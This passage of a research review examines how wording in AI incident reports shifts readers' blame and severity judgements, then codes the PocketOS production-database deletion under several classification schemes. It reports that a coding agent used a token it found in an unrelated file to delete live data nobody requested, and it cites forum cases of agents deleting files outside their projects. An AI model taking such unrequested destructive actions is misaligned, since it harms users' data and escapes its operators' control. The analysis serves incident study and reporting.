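Blame assigned to the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the hacking, but hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. A report that omits whether the user requested the harmful step could badly mislead readers, even if every verb is neutral. In the first row, the AI scored noticeably higher for causation than for blame, so results for one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

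In later studies, participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that performed the same action. When the story included the AI's developer, they gave the developer a large causal role and reduced the user's role, but did not reduce the AI's. When the story divided the AI into a language model and an agentic tool, they judged the tool to be more of a cause than the model. Readers' judgements of the Replit deletion might therefore depend on whether a report names only "the agent" or also mentions the Anthropic model it apparently ran on.

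Changes in the facts can also affect the remedies readers propose. *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) describes an experiment in which 93 construction company employees each read one of three reports of the same real accident and proposed corrective actions. One was the company's original report, which focused on human error. Another analysed weaknesses in the organisation, and the third reproduced each witness's account word for word.

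Readers of the original report focused 28% of their proposed actions on the people involved, for example through retraining, compared with 8% for readers of the report on the organisation and 5% for readers of the witness accounts. Only readers of the original proposed punishing anyone, in four of their 99 suggestions. Both alternative reports contained background facts that the original left out, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from style. In practice, style and background are hard to separate, because a reporting form with space only for "the error" leaves out the background. This experiment is the closest to how companies use incident reports, since its readers were professionals who had to propose a response.

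### Changing who can be blamed

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans involved less, when the AI seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had favoured high-status people for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a name, an age and a personal life: "He enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee, and has a dog." Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The humanised AI received about two-thirds of a point more blame, but blame on the company, the programmer and the government did not fall.

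In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. In the humanised version, the AI was named Tony and could "make intentional decisions". This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties. The AI's share was higher in the humanised version and the company's was lower, each by about a third of a standard deviation, but the company still received more than the AI.

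The fall in the company's share is weak evidence that humanising an AI protects its maker. When shares must add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share lowers another party's. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would have given p-values between 0.08 and 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The phrase "can make intentional decisions" is also a claim about what the system can do, so the version containing it changed the facts as well as the tone.

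Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an AI's share of the fault when people can no longer assign fault to the AI. Under American law an AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot hold it liable. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server after the victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

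The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. In the data-loss case, 37% of the answers assigned some fault to the AI. One juror gave the AI 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and did not want to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35%, but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

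The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear any fault and asked for new percentages. Three jurors who had given identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
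| Every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user gain, company loses | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call fault that moves to the victim or the user "blame leakage". How often it occurred depends on the standard of comparison. If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer answers for an employee, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If each remaining party's share should grow in proportion, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). The 73% therefore includes jurors who only scaled up the remaining parties' shares from their first answer.

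Some of the change in answers may have come from people reconsidering, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. The wording of the cases stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how the phrase "went rogue" would have affected answers. It does suggest that a form that lets people choose "the AI system" as the party at fault collects incomplete information about the humans. If an editor later has to reassign the AI's share of the blame to a person or a company, the editor may assign some of it to the victim. A safer form would ask about each human party separately, whether or not the respondent also blames the AI.

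The jurors' general beliefs about AI were poor predictors of blame. Those who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI, with correlations of about 0.1. Joo's first study asked instead about the particular AI in the story, and found a correlation above 0.36 between seeing a mind in it and blaming it. Petersen and Almor similarly found that a questionnaire about people's general tendency to humanise things did not predict their ratings. The description of a particular system may matter more than the reader's prior beliefs.

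### Severity, blame, causation and trust

The table lists what each experiment varied and which judgements it measured.

| Study | What varied | Severity | Blame or responsibility | Causation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky | Agentive or non-agentive verbs | No | Yes, and payments | No | No |
| Petersen and Almor | AI as agent or tool | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Anthropomorphic or edited articles | No | Yes, as a ranking | No | Confidence in safety testing |
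| O’Reilly and colleagues | Good or bad results, mentalistic descriptions | No | Yes, and intention | No | No |
| Inie and colleagues | Anthropomorphic or edited product descriptions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the means | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joo | Whether the AI seemed to have a mind | One question about harm | Yes | No | In one experiment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether the AI could bear fault | No | Yes, as legal fault | As one factor in fault | No |
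| *Accident Report Interpretation* | Style and facts of the report | No | Only through the proposed remedies | No | No |

Joo acknowledges that "responsible" can cover causation, wrongdoing, foresight and intention. A student who gave Dr. A.I. 100 points may therefore have meant that its advice caused the death, that it was at fault, or both. Carro and Lagnado avoided much of this ambiguity by asking about causation, blame and foresight separately.

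Severity can also affect blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems, for example in hiring. When participants considered a decision more harmful or less fair, they blamed the designers and users more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. Blame of the AI depended instead on whether a participant thought that blaming a machine made sense at all. An alarming report could therefore increase blame on a company because readers think the company behaved worse or because they think the damage was greater. An experiment that measures only blame cannot distinguish these explanations.

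Joo's experiments come closest to testing severity directly, with a secondary question, "How much harm do you think this event has caused?" In the experiment about violent videos, ratings of harm and disgust did not differ significantly between the humanised and the plain AI. But the experiment had only 101 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

A scale with "severity" in its name may not measure how bad an incident's consequences were. The "AI Severity Reaction" scale in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) measures whether a chatbot's mistake would make readers angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. Average scores did not differ significantly between invented information, bias and factual errors. People can be furious about a trivial mistake, so their anger is a poor measure of how bad they think the consequences were. The study also compared types of error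 rather than different descriptions of the same error.

No experiment found so far isolates the effect of wording on how severe readers judge an AI agent incident to be, so any claim that the phrase "went rogue" makes readers overestimate the damage is still a guess. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes a similar gap in research on people's sense of their own agency, where "controlled and longitudinal research is still needed".

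### The missing experiment

The experiment needs one event that readers don't already know. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to remove duplicate bookings, and the agent also deletes 300 valid ones. Staff restore them all within a day, and no patient misses an appointment. Readers would get differently worded accounts of this event, each followed by the same fact sheet. The fact sheet would cover the agent's instructions and access, the number of bookings, the recovery, and a log showing that the agent issued the delete command. It would also state that nobody has established why the agent did so.

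| Version | Key sentence |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | The agent ignored its instructions and wiped out 300 valid bookings. |
| Functional | The agent deleted 300 valid bookings, contrary to its written instructions. |
| Mechanistic | The model output a command to delete 300 valid bookings, contrary to the instructions in its input, and the clinic's software ran it. |
| Non-agentive | During the agent's run, 300 valid bookings disappeared, contrary to its written instructions. |

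Comparing readers' judgements of the anthropomorphic and functional versions would show the effect of mental and dramatic words. Comparing their judgements of the functional and non-agentive versions would show the effect of making the AI agent the subject of the sentence. Before the experiment, people who do not know its purpose should list the facts they find in each version. If the lists differ between versions, the researchers need to rewrite the sentences.

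A fifth group should read the functional version with a worse outcome, in which staff cannot recover the bookings and patients miss treatment. If this group doesn't rate the event as more severe, the scale is too insensitive, and a finding that wording has no effect would mean little. The experiment by Hou and colleagues lacked such a check for its measure of responsibility, because the warning text did not affect that measure.

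Readers would rate from 0 to 5 how severe the actual consequences were, and how severe they could plausibly have been. Each level needs a written example, such as a loss that staff repair within a day for 1 and several deaths for 5. Readers would then rate how much the agent, its developer, the clinic and the employee who gave the instruction each contributed to the incident, and how much each was to blame. These ratings would use separate scales and need not add up to 100%. Half the readers should answer the blame questions before the severity questions, since assigning blame might change how severe an event seems.

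The experiment needs readers from the general public and readers who classify incidents for a living, such as database editors, security analysts and regulators. Petersen and Almor's students cannot stand in for these experts. Within each group, the researchers should randomly assign the version each person reads, and they should record everyone's experience with agents. Experts may also disagree for reasons unrelated to wording. When two experts rated ten incidents for the MIT tracker, their agreement on severity was only fair. A short training session with the scale would reduce such disagreement.

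To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² readers per version, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. An effect as large as the one on Mrs. Smith's blame (*d* = 0.5) would require 64 readers per version. An effect of 0.2 would require 400 per version, or 2,000 members of the public for all five groups. Few professions could supply that many experts, but each expert could rate several incidents, with the wording rotated between them. The researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, for example half a level on the severity scale.

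If anthropomorphic wording raised the public's severity ratings but not the experts', database editors could keep rating incidents from full reports, but journalists would have a reason to change their headlines. If it raised both groups' ratings, editors should rate severity from a bare list of harms before they read the narrative. The MIT tracker's pipeline already works from such a list.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a near miss, such as a deletion command that the clinic's software refused. Readers in the first experiment can judge the damage from the 300 restored bookings. With a near miss, they have to imagine the damage, so the wording may influence their ratings more.

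## One deleted database coded under every scheme

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. The agent was made by Cursor and was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, have both published the command that deleted it, so the action is not in doubt. It is much less clear what the agent was allowed to do, which makes the event a good test of the classification schemes.

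### What the companies reported

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a day later, while the data was still missing. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. To do this, it used an API token (a key that lets software send commands to a service) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single `volumeDelete` command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

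In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf that the agent sent this command and that the volume held production data. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway then added the same delay to the API and announced the change on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

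Cursor apparently published no account of its own. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports no answer from either. PocketOS is therefore the only source on the agent's instructions and settings.

Crane wrote that he had created the token to manage web domains, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers narrower tokens, including some limited to one environment, but conceded that its website did not make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that nobody could have confined a token to staging. He may still be right that Railway had no token for domains alone, because Abdelwahab mentioned no token limited by type of operation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the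 agent was a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

Crane reported that the backups disappeared with the volume and that his latest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups "look unavailable", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Neither has stated which copy Railway restored, so it is unclear whether the command destroyed the ordinary backups or only hid them.

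The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours was the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then his customers were working again from the old copy, without the last three months' bookings. ABC News says the recent data came back on Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, perhaps because of time zones. Cooper counts his 30 minutes for the recovery from when he and Crane made contact, not from when the data disappeared.

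*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the agent had reportedly been told not to touch production. Crane's post contains no such instruction. He mentions "explicit safety rules", but the only wording he gives comes from the agent's output after the deletion. That output includes what seems to be a rule against guessing and a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Deleting a Railway volume is not a command in git, which is a program that tracks versions of code. The evidence supports saying that nobody asked for a deletion, but it does not establish that a written rule forbade one.

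### The codes

In the table, *settled* means the public facts support one code, *two codes* means they fit more than one, and *open* means the code depends on a missing fact. The OECD published its incident label, and Wang and colleagues apparently use this deletion as their example of *no timely intervention*. The other codes are illustrations, made by applying each scheme's definitions to the facts above.

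| Scheme and field | Code | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: type of event | Incident | Settled | PocketOS and its customers lost the use of their data |
| OECD: serious incident | Yes or no | Two codes | The definition has no threshold for "serious" harm to property |
| MIT: entity | AI or human | Two codes | The agent sent the command, but people created and stored the token |
| MIT: intent | Intentional or unintentional | Two codes | The deletion was a step in the agent's fix, but PocketOS did not expect it |
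| MIT: timing | After deployment | Settled | PocketOS was using a released product |
| Agent Incident Registry: causal role | Agent acted | Settled | Both accounts confirm the command |
| Registry: disclosure class | Safety failure | Settled | Neither account mentions an attacker |
| Registry: realised harm | Yes | Settled | Rental businesses worked without their bookings |
| Registry: autonomy | Semi-autonomous or approval-gated | Open | Nobody has stated whether a person approved the command |
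| Twelve failure modes | Boundary violation | Settled | Nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Twelve failure modes | No timely intervention | Open | The code fits unless a person approved the command |
| Twelve failure modes | No effective repair: yes or no | Two codes | Yes on 25 April, no after Railway restored the data |
| VERIS: actor | Internal, partner or unknown | Two codes | PocketOS ran the agent, Cursor supplied it, and VERIS has no value for agents |
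| VERIS: action | Misuse, hacking or error | Open | The agent's plan and full instructions are not public |
| VERIS: asset and attribute | Production database, availability | Settled | Both accounts agree |
| OWASP agentic list | Identity and privilege abuse | Settled | The agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for other work |
| OWASP agentic list | Tool misuse or rogue agents | Two codes | The choice depends on whether the token's reach counts as permission |
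| Unsafe control action by the agent | Action given when it is unsafe | Settled | The volume held live data |
| Unsafe control action by Railway's API | Needed action not given | Settled | The API neither delayed the deletion nor asked for confirmation |
| SAFE draft: unauthorised access to a third party's system | Yes or no | Two codes | The storage was PocketOS's own, but belonged to a third party from Cursor's position |
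| SB 53 (California) | Not a critical safety incident | Settled | No death or injury, no damage near $1 billion, and no sign that the model deceived Anthropic |

Eleven of the 21 rows are settled, and most of those concern the action, the object and the damage. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because every code is based on the same two companies' accounts. If both accounts were wrong about the token, for example, the OWASP code for privilege abuse would be wrong too.

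A full trace of the session would probably settle the three open rows, since it would contain the agent's instructions, its plan and any approval. Only the people who maintain the schemes can settle the seven rows with two codes, by supplying a threshold, a date, a missing category or a rule about whose point of view counts.

### Similar words and missing fields

The registry's field for causal role and the MIT field for entity record different things, though they look interchangeable. The registry's value is "agent acted", because the agent plainly took the action. The MIT field records the main cause, and an analyst could reasonably name the people who left a powerful token where the agent could reach it. Anyone who copied "agent acted" into the MIT field as "AI" would settle a dispute about the main cause without examining it.

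"Authorised" has at least three meanings in this case: within the agent's task, within the token's purpose, or within what the token technically allowed. The deletion was authorised only in the third sense. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that the agent "never exceeded the access it had been handed". That is true of what the token allowed, but nobody handed the agent the token. The same ambiguity affects the OWASP codes. Under the evidence rules for Kumar and colleagues' registry, *tool misuse* requires an agent to stay "within its granted privileges", while *rogue agents* covers harmful behaviour outside its authorised scope, so an analyst can defend either code depending on which meaning of "authorised" they choose.

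The meaning of "hazard" also differs between schemes. Wei and Heim's definition makes the hazard the token on a developer's machine, which was there before the agent started work. In STPA, the safety engineering method that the unsafe control actions come from, the hazard would be a state in which PocketOS had no usable copy of its live data. Under the OECD's definitions, the deletion is no longer a hazard, because harm followed. The first definition leads to tokens with narrower permissions and the second to separate backups, while the OECD's leads to neither remedy.

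*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) avoids double counting by requiring one primary event per record and listing causes and impacts separately. It uses the label "Autonomous Policy Violation" when an agent exceeds its boundaries without outside manipulation. The label is convenient for totals, but to apply it to PocketOS, an editor would first have to find a policy that the agent violated.

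Several fields appear under only one scheme in the table. The registry records how an event became public, VERIS records which property of the data was harmed, and SB 53 has a test for deception of the developer. Wang and colleagues' modes record whether people could stop or undo the action. Only the analysis of control actions has a separate entry for Railway's API, and without that entry the table would omit the weakness that Railway fixed within days.

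None of these schemes has a field for the purpose of a credential. Leung and colleagues come closest with a framework for insurance claims that compares an AI system's permitted state with its actual state. They score the strength of the limits from 0 to 3 and give PocketOS 0. The doubtful instruction about production doesn't affect this score, because a prohibition without technical enforcement also scores 0.

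Published entries also contain errors that no scheme would prevent. The OECD's entry lists "Real estate" among the affected industries, presumably because PocketOS serves rental businesses. It also attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, whereas Crane describes a credential mismatch and an unrequested attempt to fix it. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", which could lead someone writing an entry to record Railway as its developer. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page correctly lists Cursor as the developer, and the database lists PocketOS as the deployer.

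### How severe was it?

On 25 April the harm appeared to be the permanent loss of three months of bookings. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Two days later the harm looked more like a weekend of disruption, although Crane had expected the mismatch between billing records and customer accounts to take weeks to clear up. The OECD's entry, dated 27 April, still lists "significant data loss".

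The choice of scale makes as much difference as the date:

- The registry's field for realised harm has only two values, so PocketOS gets the same "yes" as a company that never recovers its data.
- California's law ignores the event, because its property threshold is $1 billion.
- A scale modelled on the nuclear one would add a high rating for failed safeguards. The token was too powerful, the API asked for no confirmation and imposed no delay, and the ordinary backups were unavailable to the customer.

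A rating for safeguards also captures events that cause no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose developers had switched off approval for each command, on machines with credentials that reached production databases. Two agents ran commands there that deleted whole tables. Both tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the organisation reasonably classed the actions as authorised and recorded no security incident. But the agents had much the same dangerous combination of access and independence as the one at PocketOS, and a different task could have ended in the loss of live data. The case is anonymised and does not show how common such setups are.

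The harm rating can also change after an incident while the safeguards rating stays the same. The recovery would lower the harm rating for PocketOS but not the safeguards rating, because Railway's later repair did not change what had protected the data on 24 April.

### Where one incident ends

Sidhu and colleagues list the beginning and end of an incident among the field's unsolved problems. They point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date without defining it, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For PocketOS there are at least four candidates:

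1. nine seconds after the command, when the deletion finished;
2. 26 April, when Railway restored the data;
3. the following week, when Railway announced the delay for API deletions;
4. some weeks later, when PocketOS had corrected its billing records.

Two fields would remove the ambiguity, one for when the harm ended and one for when the weakness was fixed. The start of the incident also needs a rule. The first action outside the task was probably the search for a token, but only the delete command has been independently confirmed.

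Recurrence is harder to code. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a customer reports that an agent left its project and deleted a local Documents folder. A reply calls destructive commands outside the project "a known issue". It explains that Cursor protects outside files from editing tools but not from terminal commands, and that an agent with Auto-Run on runs commands without confirmation. In another thread, *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a reply explains that a badly formatted Windows command can delete far more than intended.

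The two forum cases involve the same tool and type of harm as PocketOS, but the known causes differ. In the forum cases, agents ran commands on the users' own computers. At PocketOS, the agent used a credential it had found to send a command to a cloud provider. The AI Incident Database requires variants to have the same causes, so the two forum cases might belong together, but PocketOS should remain separate. Even if PocketOS turned out to have used Auto-Run too, the three cases would share only a contributing factor, not a common cause.

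The registry's total is different because Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has. PocketOS and all its rental customers therefore count once, and the total doesn't show how many people were affected.

Both approaches would be harder to apply to copies of the same agent. Suppose a faulty model update leads agents at 40 companies to each delete a storage volume on the same afternoon. There would be one fault, 40 deletions and perhaps thousands of affected customers. An engineer needs the number of faults, an insurer needs the number of deletions, and a regulator probably needs all three numbers.

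A workable rule would be to count each agent's run as a separate occurrence, unless the agents affected one another's actions, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Occurrences with the same established cause would share a failure number, and the number of affected parties would have its own field. The 40 deletions would be 40 occurrences of one failure. PocketOS would be one occurrence with an unknown number of affected businesses, and its failure number would stay provisional until somebody examined the trace. This rule depends on knowing the cause, which outsiders often can't establish. But an editor can merge two provisional numbers later more easily than split a record that never listed the occurrences separately.

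### A model report

The following report is an illustration. No standards body has adopted its format.

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent sent Railway's API a command that deleted a storage volume holding PocketOS's production database. The agent used a valid token with access to the whole Railway account, and the API ran the command immediately, without asking for confirmation. PocketOS and Railway both confirm this. PocketOS also reports that the agent was working on a staging task and running Claude Opus 4.6, and that PocketOS's customers were missing three months of bookings. Railway restored the data on about 26 April and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. The command appears to have gone beyond the agent's task, since PocketOS reports that nobody requested a deletion. The agent may have treated the volume as part of staging. Its later output includes this explanation, but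 no published trace confirms it. It is not known whether the model's inputs included a written rule against deleting volumes, whether a person approved the command or somebody had switched approval off, whether the command destroyed the ordinary backups, or which copy Railway restored. Cursor has published no account of the event.

The first sentence makes the agent the subject because both companies confirm that it sent the command. Crane and Abdelwahab also write that the agent "decided" to delete the volume, but the report omits that word because nobody has published reasoning in which the agent compared options. The report treats the agent's so-called confession as a later output that might explain the action, so it lists the claim about staging under inference.

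The API has its own sentence so that readers can see that the agent and the API could each be fixed. A version that mentioned only the agent would be equally accurate, but other Railway customers would learn less from it. The description omits the nine-second figure because Crane is its only source and it adds little once the reader knows that the API ran the command immediately.

Listing the written rule under unknown could seem too lenient to the agent, because Crane is certain that the agent broke its rules, and he may be right. The alternative is to repeat an instruction about production that his post does not contain. PocketOS could settle the point by publishing its project rules, Cursor's records might show whether anybody approved the command, and Railway could identify the backup.
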